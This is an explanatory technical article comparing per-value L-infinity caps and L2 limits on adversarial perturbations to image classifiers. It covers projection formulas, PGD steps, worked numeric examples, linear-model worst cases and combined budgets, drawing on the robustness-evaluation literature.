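# Limiting adversarial image perturbations with per-value clipping and L2 projection: what each limit guarantees

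## What is an adversarial perturbation, and why is its size limited?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that is meant to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The standard example is a change to a picture given to an image classifier, a model that labels pictures. A person sees little or no difference in the altered picture, but the classifier gives it a different label. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counts this among evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes the input without changing the trained model.

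A classifier receives a colour image as a list of numbers, which are the red, green and blue intensities of each pixel. These intensities, called values here, are scaled to run from 0 to 1. The number of values, d, is 3,072 for a 32×32 image and 150,528 for a 224×224 image. The perturbation δ is a second list of the same length, and adding it to the original image x gives the altered image x + δ.

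To choose δ, the attacker needs a measure of how wrong the model is. The loss L serves for this: it grows as the model f gives less probability to the correct label y. The attacker's problem is then to

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ in S,

where S is the set of perturbations that the rules allow. (An attacker who wants one particular wrong label lowers the loss for that label instead.) The notation S comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*.

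### Why there has to be a limit

If S contained every possible δ, the attacker could replace x with any other picture x′ by setting δ = x′ − x. For example, the attacker could turn a photograph of a cat into a photograph of a dog. The classifier would correctly output "dog", but the loss would be very large because it is still computed with the label "cat". Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, restrict the attacker partly because large changes that alter what a picture means would trivially defeat any defence.

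Limiting the size of a perturbation is meant to keep the image's original label correct. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They assumed that imperceptibly small changes do not normally change what an image shows, but this assumption fails once the limit is loose enough. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tried limits of up to 128 on an intensity scale of 0 to 255. At the high end, their simplest attack produced images that people could not recognise, and they kept their later experiments to 16 or less.

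A size limit is one part of a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to falsify or trivially false. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds two practical reasons for constraints: the altered input must remain valid, and the attacker may need to avoid notice.

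Real attackers probably don't respect such limits. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) describe a range of possible rules, from requiring that nobody can tell the altered picture from the original, through requiring only that the content is preserved, to allowing any input. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match, for example, can crop the video or re-film a television screen, because viewers will tolerate it. They concluded that papers on small perturbations had mostly studied toy games with no specific security concern behind them. NIST also reports a case in which researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made them by simple means such as cropping, masking and blurring.

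Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the small-perturbation threat model is "highly limited" but defend it as an exercise. A model that fails within a small limit will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker, though a model that passes may still fail against one. This justifies using norm limits to test models, but it gives no reason to think that real attackers stay within them.

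### Measuring the size of a change

A norm turns a perturbation into a single number. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any one value, and the L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length:

‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²)

An image of one pixel has d = 3 values. If x = (0.50, 0.20, 0.90) and δ = (0.02, −0.03, 0.06), the altered pixel is x + δ = (0.52, 0.17, 0.96). The L-infinity norm of δ is its largest absolute change, 0.06. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, √(0.0004 + 0.0009 + 0.0036) = √0.0049 = 0.07.

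An L-infinity limit caps the change to each value at ε∞ in either direction. An L2 limit caps the length of the whole perturbation at ε2. The perturbed images that satisfy a limit form a "ball" around the original image. The L2 ball is round, with radius ε2. The L-infinity ball for an image with three values is a cube with sides of 2ε∞. The example perturbation lies inside the round ball of radius 0.08 but outside the cube for a cap of 0.05. A perturbation is feasible if it satisfies every stated limit.

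Projection replaces an infeasible perturbation with the nearest feasible one, measured by Euclidean distance even when the limit is a cap on each value. With a cap, projection clips each value separately, and with an L2 ball, it scales down the whole perturbation.

Changing the norm changes what is being tested, so Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, includes both the norm and the radius in the definition of an adversarial example. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to resist perturbations of L2 length up to 1.5. A successful attack with an L-infinity norm below 0.1 is worth knowing about, but it breaks the defence only if its L2 length is also at most 1.5.

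### What 8/255 means

Papers usually write the cap as a fraction over 255 because an ordinary image file stores each value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. On the 0-to-1 scale, neighbouring levels are therefore 1/255 apart, or about 0.0039. A cap of 8/255, about 0.031, lets each value move up or down by up to eight levels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a classifier should ignore changes smaller than 1/255 if the sensor or file discards all detail finer than that, because such changes carry no information.

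The size of a cap depends on the scale of the pixel values. Goodfellow and colleagues also report an attack with a cap of 0.007, which was one level on the input range of the network they attacked. On the 0-to-1 scale, 0.007 is nearly two levels.

Recent papers use a wide range of limits. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), which studies the classification of marked ballots, lists per-value caps from 4/255 to 255/255, the last of which is no limit at all. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) uses a cap of 16/255 for some attacks and an L2 limit of 2 for others. These two numbers aren't directly comparable because the L2 limit applies to the length of the perturbation over the whole image.

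"Per-value" would be a more accurate name for the clipping operation that Kurakin and colleagues call "per-pixel". Carlini and colleagues likewise describe the cap as a bound on the change to any individual pixel. The formula in Kurakin and colleagues' paper has three indices, two for the position and one for the colour channel, so it clips a pixel's red, green and blue values separately. Under a cap of 8/255, an attacker may raise a pixel's red by eight levels, lower its green by eight and raise its blue by eight, which moves the pixel √3 × 8/255, or about 0.054, in colour space.

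### One iteration of projected gradient descent

Nobody can in general compute the worst perturbation in S exactly for a deep network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for a bad one. It needs a white-box attacker, one who knows the model fully and can therefore calculate gradients. (The attack climbs the loss; the word "descent" fits because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

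In this example, the cap is 8, the step size is 2, and one pixel's perturbation so far is (7, −3, 0), all in units of 1/255.

1. **Gradient.** The attacker computes how fast the loss would rise if each value of the current altered image increased. Say the answer is (0.9, −0.2, 0.05).
2. **Step.** Each value moves by the step size in the direction of its gradient's sign, here by +2, −2 and +2. The perturbation becomes (9, −5, 2).
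3. **Return to the feasible set.** The 9 exceeds the cap, and projection brings the perturbation to (8, −5, 2). The attack also keeps every value of the altered image between 0 and 1.
4. **Repeat.** The attacker computes a fresh gradient at the new image and goes round again.

*Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) uses this loop in its L-infinity tests, projecting onto the ball after each step and clipping the inputs to the range 0 to 1.

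Close to the current image, the loss changes by roughly g₁δ₁ + … + g_dδ_d, where g is the gradient and δ is the perturbation. A per-value cap restricts each δᵢ separately, so the attacker gains most by setting every δᵢ to the full size of the cap, with the sign of its gᵢ. The total gain is then ε∞ times the sum of the |gᵢ|. This is why gradients of 0.9 and 0.05 lead to steps of the same size. An L2 limit instead restricts the length of the whole perturbation, so the best direction is the gradient itself, and the gain is ε2‖g‖₂. Zhao derives both gains from Hölder's inequality. PGD works with either norm if its step and projection match that norm.

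The same sum explains how changes too small to see can matter. Goodfellow and colleagues considered a linear model, which multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights' average size is m, an attacker who moves every value by ε∞ in the worst direction shifts the output by ε∞ × m × d. With ε∞ = 8/255 and m = 0.01, the shift is about 0.96 for a 32×32 colour image and about 47 for a 224×224 one, because the larger image has 49 times as many values.

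A single large step takes little compute, but *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) points out that it moves by the fixed amount ε and leaves most of the ball unexplored. Taking repeated steps helps, as does restarting from random points in the ball. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that attacks which use only gradients will rarely do much better than PGD. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) still treats PGD with random restarts as the standard reference attack for L-infinity robustness.

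### How the limits came into use

NIST traces adversarial examples to 2004 work on linear spam filters. Szegedy and colleagues found them in deep image classifiers in 2013, and Biggio and colleagues independently published a similar gradient-based method the same year. Szegedy and colleagues chose a wrong label and searched for the perturbation with the smallest L2 norm that produced it, without setting a limit on the norm in advance. They did require the perturbed image's values to stay between 0 and 1.

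They compared adversarial perturbations with random noise on handwritten digits. Perturbations with a root-mean-square change of about 0.06 per value reduced a simple classifier's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51 per cent. The direction of a change therefore matters a great deal, and a norm measures only its size.

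In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues instead fixed the cap and maximised the loss within it in one step, using what they called the fast gradient sign method. With a cap of 0.25, one of their networks misclassified 89.4 per cent of altered handwritten digits. That cap would be very large for a photograph, but they defended it for digits because each value means roughly "ink" or "no ink", and people read the altered digits without difficulty.

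In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues took many small steps and clipped the result after each one. For a cap of 8 levels, their rule gives ten steps of one level each. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues described the clipping as a projection onto a general set S. They also trained networks on the worst images PGD could find, a method called adversarial training. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks kept more than 89 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits and 46 per cent on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour photographs.

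### Two meanings of "guarantee"

Mądry and colleagues wanted more than good scores. They wanted a guarantee, and in discussions of perturbation limits that word covers two different things.

Per-value clipping guarantees that no value in the altered image differs from the original by more than ε∞, and L2 projection guarantees that the perturbation's L2 norm is at most ε2. Anyone with both images can check these limits by subtracting one image from the other and measuring the difference, without knowing which model the attack targeted.

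The other is a fact about the model, namely that its label stays the same for every perturbation in S. Zhao calls a proof of this a robustness certificate. Mądry and colleagues use "guarantee" in this sense when they say that if the loss is small for all allowed perturbations, no allowed attack fools the network. Clipping and scaling provide only the fact about the image.

For example, suppose a linear classifier computes the score −2x₁ + 3x₂ − 6x₃ + b for a one-pixel image and chooses the label by the sign of the score. The earlier perturbation, (0.02, −0.03, 0.06), has an L2 norm of 0.07 and lowers the score by 0.49, whatever the value of b. If b is such that the original pixel scores 0.55, the altered pixel scores 0.06 and keeps its label. If b is 0.2 smaller, the original scores 0.35, the altered pixel scores −0.14, and the label flips. For a linear classifier, the safe radius, meaning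 the L2 norm below which no perturbation can change the label, is exactly the absolute value of the original score divided by the L2 norm of the weights, which is 7 here. The safe radius is therefore about 0.079 with the larger b and 0.05 with the smaller one.

Deep networks have no such simple formula, and an attack tries only some of the perturbations in the set S. Kurakin and colleagues warn that none of their methods guarantees a misclassification. A failed attack also does not show that every other perturbation in S would fail. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* shows how much the result can depend on the search effort. With the cap fixed at 0.375/255, less than half of one intensity level, switching from a 10-step to a 100-step PGD attack lowered the measured robustness of one image model, ViT-B/16, by 27.7 percentage points. The drop was 1.7 points for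 DINO ViT-B/16, which has the same architecture but was trained with a different method.

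## What does each limit guarantee on its own?

The per-value cap and the L2 limit allow an attacker to make very different changes to an image.

### The per-value cap

Under a cap, projection treats each value's change separately:

δᵢ ← min(max(δᵢ, −ε∞), ε∞).

Clipping leaves a change δᵢ as it is if it lies between −ε∞ and ε∞, and moves any other change to the nearer end of that interval. *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks* (Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues, 2021) writes the same operation as the sign of δᵢ times the smaller of |δᵢ| and ε∞.

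Clipping δ gives the nearest perturbation that satisfies the cap. The squared distance from δ to a candidate δ′ is (δ₁ − δ′₁)² + … + (δ_d − δ′_d)², with one term for each value. The cap restricts each value separately, so each term can be minimized independently. Clipping does this by setting each value to the closest one the cap allows.

Clipping the one-pixel perturbation (0.02, −0.03, 0.06) from the previous section to a cap of 8/255, or about 0.0314, gives (0.02, −0.03, 0.0314). The change in blue was twice the size of the change in green, and now the two are almost equal. Clipping has changed the perturbation's direction as well as its length, which falls from 0.070 to 0.048.

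The cap guarantees that no value moves by more than ε∞, which also bounds the L2 length. The longest perturbation within the cap moves all d values by the full ε∞, so its length is √(d × ε∞²) = ε∞√d. At 8/255, that is 1.74 for a 32×32 colour image and 12.2 for a 224×224 one. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) uses the same calculation to get a length of about 5 (4.6 before rounding) for a cap of 3/255 on 224×224 images. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) uses the inequality to extend results proved for L2 limits to caps, with a radius up to √d times larger. This is valid, but the increase in radius can be large, because √d is 55 for the smaller image and 388 for the larger.

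Engineers often express the size of an image change as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. It starts from the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared changes, ‖δ‖₂²/d. The PSNR is then

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(peak² / mean squared error),

where the peak is the largest possible value, here 1. A higher PSNR means a smaller change. Under a cap, the mean squared error is at most ε∞², so the PSNR is at least −20 log₁₀(ε∞). At 8/255 this comes to 30.07 dB. The number of values has cancelled out, so the same minimum holds for an image of any size. Halving the cap raises it by about 6 dB.

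Real attacks come close to this minimum. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2022) measured the PSNR of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 under a cap of 0.03, for which the minimum is 30.46 dB. PGD images averaged 31.16 dB, and images from AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, averaged 30.75 dB. These figures correspond to root-mean-square changes of roughly 0.028 and 0.029 per value, so most values must have moved by nearly the full cap.

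The cap places no limit on how many pixels the attacker changes, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. In what they call an extreme example, they made Inception v3, a classifier of ordinary photographs, mislabel images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. Such a change moves each value by at most one level, which guarantees a PSNR of at least 48 dB. Even a very small average change therefore doesn't guarantee that the label stays the same.

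### The L2 limit

Under an L2 limit, projection multiplies the whole perturbation by one number:

δ ← δ × min(1, ε2/‖δ‖₂).

If the length is already within the limit, the multiplier is 1 and nothing changes. Otherwise the new length is exactly ε2. With ε2 = 0.035, the perturbation (0.02, −0.03, 0.06), whose length is 0.07, shrinks by half to (0.01, −0.015, 0.03). All three values are halved, so the change in blue is still twice as large as the change in green, and the perturbation keeps its direction.

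The triangle inequality shows that the scaled perturbation is the feasible point nearest to δ. Any feasible δ′ has length at most ε2, so its distance from δ is at least ‖δ‖₂ − ε2. The scaled perturbation lies at exactly that distance. Any other feasible point is farther away because it is shorter or points in a different direction.

Akhtar and colleagues use the formula in the form given above, which has the minor practical flaw of dividing by zero when the perturbation is zero. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, write the projection as ε2 × δ / max(ε2, ‖δ‖₂), which handles zero correctly and gives the same result for every other perturbation.

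The L2 limit guarantees a mean squared error of at most ε2²/d. For ε2 = 0.5 and a 32×32 colour image, that is 0.25/3,072, or about 0.00008, which means a PSNR of at least about 40.9 dB. Tran and colleagues measured 40.89 dB under this limit for both PGD and AutoAttack, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a set of equally small photographs in 100 classes. The figures match because the attacks used the whole limit, in which case the PSNR depends only on ε2 and d. Tran and colleagues remark that PSNR is basically an L2 measure. Reporting it for an attack that uses its full L2 limit gives no further information about how the altered picture looks.

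Unlike the cap's guarantee, the L2 limit's guarantee depends on the image size. An L2 limit of 0.5 guarantees at least 57.8 dB on a 224×224 image, because the same length is spread over 49 times as many values as in a 32×32 image. Keeping the minimum at 40.9 dB would require raising the limit to 3.5. Readers therefore can't tell much about the average change from an L2 limit without knowing the image size.

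A single value gets much weaker protection. No value can change by more than the length of the whole perturbation, so a limit of 0.5 lets one value move by up to 0.5, or about 127 of the 255 steps between black and full intensity. An attacker who divides the limit equally among k values moves each by ε2/√k:

| Values changed (k) | Change to each, with ε2 = 0.5 | In steps of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 127.5 |
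| 4 | 0.25 | 63.8 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 12.8 |
| 3,072 (all of a 32×32 image) | 0.009 | 2.3 |

All four perturbations have the same L2 length. On a 32×32 image they also have the same mean squared error and the same PSNR.

Once ε2 reaches 1, the L2 limit no longer restricts how much a single value can change, since no value in a valid image can change by more than 1. Some papers use larger limits than this. Maini and colleagues use 2.0 for handwritten digits, and Akhtar and colleagues use 4,500 for photographs on the 0-to-255 scale, which is 17.6 on the 0-to-1 scale.

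### The worst case for a linear model

The two sets of perturbations differ in shape, and a linear model shows exactly what that difference is worth to an attacker. With weights w₁ to w_d, a perturbation changes the model's score by

w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + w_dδ_d.

Suppose the attacker wants to raise the score. Under a cap, the best choice is δᵢ = ε∞ × sign(wᵢ) for every value, just as it was with the gradient in the previous section. The largest possible gain is

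ε∞(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) = ε∞‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute weights.

Under an L2 limit, a larger change to one value leaves less length for the others. The sum above equals ‖w‖₂ × ‖δ‖₂ × cos θ, where θ is the angle between the weights and the perturbation. The cosine is at most 1 and reaches 1 when the two point the same way. The best perturbation is therefore ε2 × w/‖w‖₂, and the largest gain is

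ε2‖w‖₂.

To lower the score, the attacker reverses every sign.

The linear classifier in the previous section had weights (−2, 3, −6), so ‖w‖₁ = 11 and ‖w‖₂ = 7. The perturbation (0.02, −0.03, 0.06) is −0.01 times those weights, so no perturbation of the same L2 length lowers the score by more than the 0.49 it did. Changing only the blue value by that length would lower the score by 0.42, even though blue has the largest weight in absolute value. With a cap of 0.06 per value and no L2 limit, the attacker would choose (0.06, −0.06, 0.06) and lower the score by 0.06 × 11 = 0.66.

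Zhao notes that the same norms give the distance to the decision boundary. Dividing the original score by ‖w‖₂ gives the safe L2 radius, and dividing it by ‖w‖₁ gives the safe cap. With ‖w‖₁ = 11, a pixel that scores 0.55 keeps its label under every cap below 0.55/11 = 0.05.

Hölder's inequality also gives the largest gain for a limit ε on a general Lp norm, which is the p-th root of the sum of |δᵢ|ᵖ. That gain is ε‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The L2 norm pairs with itself, and L-infinity pairs with L1. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) proves that an attacker can reach this bound in both directions, so the attacker can shift a linear output by any amount from −ε‖w‖_q to +ε‖w‖_q.

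#### How the gain depends on the weights

If every weight has the same size m, the gain is ε∞ × m × d under a cap and ε2 × m × √d under an L2 limit. Going from a 32×32 image to a 224×224 image therefore multiplies the gain by 49 under a cap and by 7 under an L2 limit. With m = 0.01, a cap of 8/255 gave gains of about 0.96 and 47 for these two image sizes in the previous section, while an L2 limit of 0.5 gives about 0.28 and 1.9.

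The comparison reverses if the model depends on a single value with weight w. The cap then allows a gain of 0.031|w|, and the L2 limit allows 0.5|w|, about 16 times as much. Attacks under the cap are most dangerous to models that add up many weak features because, according to Zhao, the attacker can shift all of them in the harmful direction at once. The L2 limit allows a larger gain than the cap against a model that relies on a few strong features.

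Moving every value helps the attacker only if the signs are right. With random signs, the average gain is zero and its typical size is ε∞‖w‖₂. If the weights are equal in magnitude, that is √d times smaller than the worst case, or about 55 times smaller for a 32×32 colour image. An experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues is consistent with this. A network trained on handwritten digits with a random change of +ε∞ or −ε∞ to every pixel still misclassified 86.2 per cent of examples from the fast gradient sign method, compared with 89.4 per cent for a network without such training. Training on the sign-method examples themselves reduced the error rate to 17.9 per cent.

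For logistic regression, a linear model that chooses between two classes, the sign attack is exactly the worst case within the cap. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell 3s from 7s, and the attack raised its error from 1.6 to 99 per cent under a cap of 0.25. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) uses this exactness to write the attack on a two-feature model as a fixed shift of the training data, then analyses the resulting classifier. With more than two classes, the sign attack may not be the worst case, since one perturbation usually can't line up with every class's weights. In a deep network, the attack uses the gradient in place of w, and the gradient describes the loss only near the current image.

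### From the worst case to the attack's steps

PGD copes with the changing gradient by solving the linear problem again at every step. Maini and colleagues define a step of size α as the move that raises the linear approximation most among all moves whose norm is at most α. Replacing w with the gradient g in the results above gives the two standard steps:

- α × sign(g) for an L-infinity limit;
- α × g/‖g‖₂ for an L2 limit.

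The second is the gradient rescaled to a fixed length. Maini and colleagues explain that raw gradients at unaltered images are typically too small for efficient progress. Dividing by the gradient's length becomes numerically unstable when the gradient is close to zero, and *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* uses a small constant to guard against this. *NERO-Net* (2026), which searches for robust network designs, presents the L2 attack as a version of the L-infinity attack that uses the normalised gradient instead of its sign and L2 projection instead of clipping.

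A single formula in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) connects the two steps. For an Lp limit with p above 1, the step for each value is

α × sign(gᵢ) × (|gᵢ|/‖g‖_q)^(q−1).

At p = 2, q is also 2, and the formula gives the normalised gradient. As p grows, q approaches 1 and the exponent approaches 0, so every value moves by nearly the full α. For a gradient of (0.9, −0.2, 0.05) and α = 1, the steps are:

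| Norm | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.97 | −0.22 | 0.05 |
| L4 | 0.96 | −0.58 | 0.37 |
| L-infinity | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The L2 step changes almost entirely the red value, where the gradient is large. The sign step ignores the gradient's magnitudes and changes all three values by the same amount.

That loss of information can affect a robustness test. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) compares image classifiers trained by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards, with classifiers trained on labelled examples. Without adversarial training, the reinforcement-learning models were much more robust to L2 PGD on CIFAR-10, but their advantage under L-infinity PGD never exceeded 4 percentage points. The paper attributes this difference to reinforcement learning making the gradient a poor guide for attacks, which hurts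 an attack that uses the full gradient more than one that uses only its signs. If so, part of the L2 advantage came from adversarial images being harder to find, and a better search might remove that part. With adversarial training, the advantage held under both norms.

### Which attacker does each limit describe?

A per-value cap lets an attacker change every value in an image slightly. Changing one value doesn't reduce how much the others can change, so the attacker has no reason to skip any value that would help the attack. The most common cap for CIFAR images is 8/255, according to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026).

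An L2 limit caps the sum of the squared changes to an image's values. Doubling the change to one value quadruples its contribution to that sum. Within the limit, an attacker can concentrate the changes in any few values or spread them thinly across many, and the best choice depends on the model.

A model can resist one of these attackers and fail against the other. Maini and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits against one kind of attack at a time and then tested them against both:

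| Trained against | Accuracy under L-infinity attacks, cap 0.3 | Accuracy under L2 attacks, limit 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity PGD | 90.3% | 13.6% |
| L2 PGD | 0.4% | 69.2% |

A perturbation can meet either limit and still exceed the other. A digit image has 784 values, so changing each one by the per-value cap of 0.3 gives an L2 length of 8.4, far above the L2 limit of 2.0. A perturbation within the L2 limit can turn a single value from black to white, which is a much larger change than the cap allows.

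The 13.6 per cent figure also depended on the choice of attacks. L2 PGD by itself left the first network with 68.8 per cent accuracy. The Boundary Attack, which needs no gradients, reduced it to 18.2 per cent, and the full set of attacks reduced it to 13.6 per cent. The contrast was weaker on CIFAR-10, with a cap of 0.03 and an L2 limit of 0.5. The network trained against L-infinity attacks kept 50.7 per cent accuracy under L-infinity attacks and 57.3 per cent under L2 attacks. The network trained against L2 attacks kept 28.3 per cent under L-infinity attacks and 61.6 per cent under L2 attacks.

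Comparisons like these depend on the sizes of the limits as well as on the norms. Tran and colleagues conclude that L2 attacks produce the cleanest images but are less effective. Against a CIFAR-10 model trained by Maini and colleagues' method to resist several norms, AutoAttack left 65.9 per cent accuracy under L2 and 44.1 per cent under L-infinity. However, Tran and colleagues set the L2 limit at 0.5, while their L-infinity limit of 0.03 allows an L2 length of up to 1.66. That is more than three times the L2 limit, and the difference alone accounts for the gap of about 10 dB in PSNR. The results therefore show that a smaller total change does less damage and leaves a cleaner image, but not that L2 attacks have these effects at equal length.

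### Sparsity and smoothness from L1 to L2

In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) dealt with unequal limits by matching attacks by their effect on accuracy. They varied p from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05. For each model, data set and p, they set the limit so that accuracy fell to a third of its normal level. They then measured the shape of the perturbations. The study covered nine image models, both convolutional networks and transformers, and four data sets, including flowers and traffic signs.

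By a sparse perturbation, Duhme and colleagues mean one with most of its change in a few values. Very small changes to the rest count for little. One of their two measures is the Hoyer measure,

(√d − ‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂) / (√d − 1).

The Hoyer sparsity measure is 0 when all the changes have equal size, as when every value moves by the full cap, and 1 when only one value changes. For the perturbation (0.02, −0.03, 0.06), it is 0.22. The other measure, the Gini index, is better known as a measure of income inequality.

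A smooth perturbation varies gradually across the image. Two of the three smoothness measures compare the perturbation with a blurred copy, because blurring changes a smooth perturbation very little. The third measures how well each pixel's neighbours predict its value.

Smoothness rose with p and levelled off at about 1.4. Sparsity generally fell as p increased, most steeply between 1.4 and 1.8, but it peaked near 1.3. That peak is surprising because researchers usually associate the L1 norm with sparse solutions. Duhme and colleagues found the best compromise between sparsity and smoothness at p values from 1.3 to 1.5. The best values for convolutional networks clustered near 1.3, while those for transformers varied more and were often between 1.4 and 1.5.

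The peak in sparsity is hard to interpret. The study used one attack algorithm at p = 1 and another from p = 1.01 upwards, and Duhme and colleagues attribute the peak mainly to this switch. But the switch can't by itself explain why sparsity was higher at p = 1.3 than just below it, where the algorithm was the same. The paper is also inconsistent about which algorithm gives sparser perturbations.

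The "best compromise" also depends on a scoring rule. Duhme and colleagues rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1 for each model and data set, then chose the p with the highest minimum score across the measures. This rescaling makes a measure that barely changes with p count as much as one that changes a lot.

Adversarial training had a clearer effect. Duhme and colleagues trained the models further on batches in which three-quarters of the images were adversarial, with p drawn at random between 1 and 2. Attacks on these models were less sparse, and with p near 1 they had to alter almost the whole image. A norm that favours sparse changes therefore does not guarantee sparse attacks on a model trained to resist them.

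For L2 limits, the study indicates that a somewhat lower p would give sparser perturbations of about the same smoothness. It did not test L-infinity limits. The linear analysis predicts that a capped attacker will make changes of nearly equal size, which is as far from sparse as possible, but it doesn't predict smoothness. For example, a perturbation that alternates between +ε∞ and −ε∞ from one pixel to the next has equal magnitudes and is very rough.

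### Guarantees and freedoms

| | Cap ε∞ | L2 limit ε2 |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | Clip each δᵢ to the range −ε∞ to ε∞ | Multiply δ by min(1, ε2/‖δ‖₂) |
| Direction of δ | Changes if some values exceed the cap, unless all shrink in the same proportion | Stays the same |
| Largest change to one value | ε∞ | ε2, or 1 if ε2 is larger |
| Largest L2 length | ε∞√d | ε2 |
| Largest mean squared error | ε∞² | ε2²/d |
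| Lowest PSNR, 32×32 colour image | 30.07 dB at 8/255 | 40.9 dB at 0.5 |
| Lowest PSNR, 224×224 colour image | 30.07 dB at 8/255 | 57.8 dB at 0.5 |
| Largest gain against linear weights w | ε∞‖w‖₁ | ε2‖w‖₂ |
| Matching attack step | Sign of the gradient | Normalised gradient |
| What the attacker may still do | Move every value by the full cap at once | Concentrate the whole change in a few values |

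## When both limits apply, which one restricts the attacker?

A combined budget requires a perturbation to satisfy the cap and the L2 limit at once. The sizes of the two limits determine whether both have any effect:

- If ε2 ≤ ε∞, the cap is redundant, because no single value can change by more than ε2.
- If ε2 ≥ ε∞√d, the L2 limit is redundant, because no perturbation within the cap is longer than ε∞√d.
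- If ε2 lies between ε∞ and ε∞√d, each limit rules out some perturbations that the other allows. The cap stops the attacker from putting the whole length into one value, and the L2 limit stops the attacker from moving every value by the full cap.

For a 32×32 colour image and a cap of 8/255, both limits restrict the attacker when the L2 limit ε2 is between 0.031 and 1.74. The usual L2 limit of 0.5 is well inside that range. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) gives the corresponding condition for an L1 limit, which must lie between ε∞ and ε∞d. On CIFAR-10 with the same cap, the upper end is 96.4, far above the usual L1 limit of 12.

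### How many values can reach the cap?

Moving k values by the full cap uses up kε∞² of squared length, and the L2 limit allows ε2². The number of values that can sit at the cap is therefore about

k = (ε2/ε∞)².

| | 32×32 colour image | 224×224 colour image |
|---|---|---|
| Number of values, d | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Cap, ε∞ | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| L2 limit, ε2 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Values that can reach the cap | 254 | about 36,577 |
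| Share of all values | 8.3% | 24% |
| Change to each value if the attacker spreads ε2 evenly | 2.3/255 | 2.0/255 |

In the smaller image, an attacker who moves 254 values by eight levels uses almost all of the L2 budget and can barely change the other 2,818. The attacker can instead move all 3,072 values by 2.3 levels, in which case the cap of eight levels has no effect. Which limit restricts the attacker therefore depends on the model as well as the budget. It is the cap if the model is sensitive to a few values, and the L2 limit if the sensitivity is spread over many.

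The number of values that can reach the cap at once, k, doesn't depend on the image size, so it is a smaller share of the values in a larger image. With a cap of 8/255 and an L2 limit of 0.5, k is 254 in a 224×224 image too, which is 0.17 per cent of the image's values.

### The worst case for a linear model under both limits

For a linear model with weights w₁ to w_d, the feasible perturbation that raises the score most is

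δᵢ = sign(wᵢ) × min(ε∞, t|wᵢ|),

where t is one positive number for the whole image, chosen so that the length of δ equals ε2. If the attacker can move every value with a nonzero weight by the full cap without exceeding ε2, the sign solution from the previous section is still the best.

The formula follows from comparing how much each change raises the score with how much it adds to the squared length. Enlarging the change to value i by a small amount h raises the score by |wᵢ|h and the squared length by about 2|δᵢ|h, so the gain per unit of squared length is |wᵢ|/(2|δᵢ|). If two values below the cap had different ratios, the attacker could shrink the change with the lower ratio and enlarge the other, raising the score without adding length. At the best perturbation, all values below the cap therefore have the same ratio, which means that |δᵢ| = t|wᵢ|. A value at the cap can have a higher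 ratio because the attacker cannot enlarge its change any further.

To find t, start with the best perturbation under the L2 limit alone. Fix any value that exceeds the cap at the cap, and rescale the others in proportion to their weights so that the whole perturbation just reaches the L2 limit. Repeat until no value exceeds the cap.

For example, take w = (2, 1), a cap of 0.8 and an L2 limit of 1:

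| Limits | Best perturbation | Length | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap only | (0.8, 0.8) | 1.131 | 2.4 |
| L2 limit only | (0.894, 0.447) | 1 | 2.236 |
| Both | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 2.2 |

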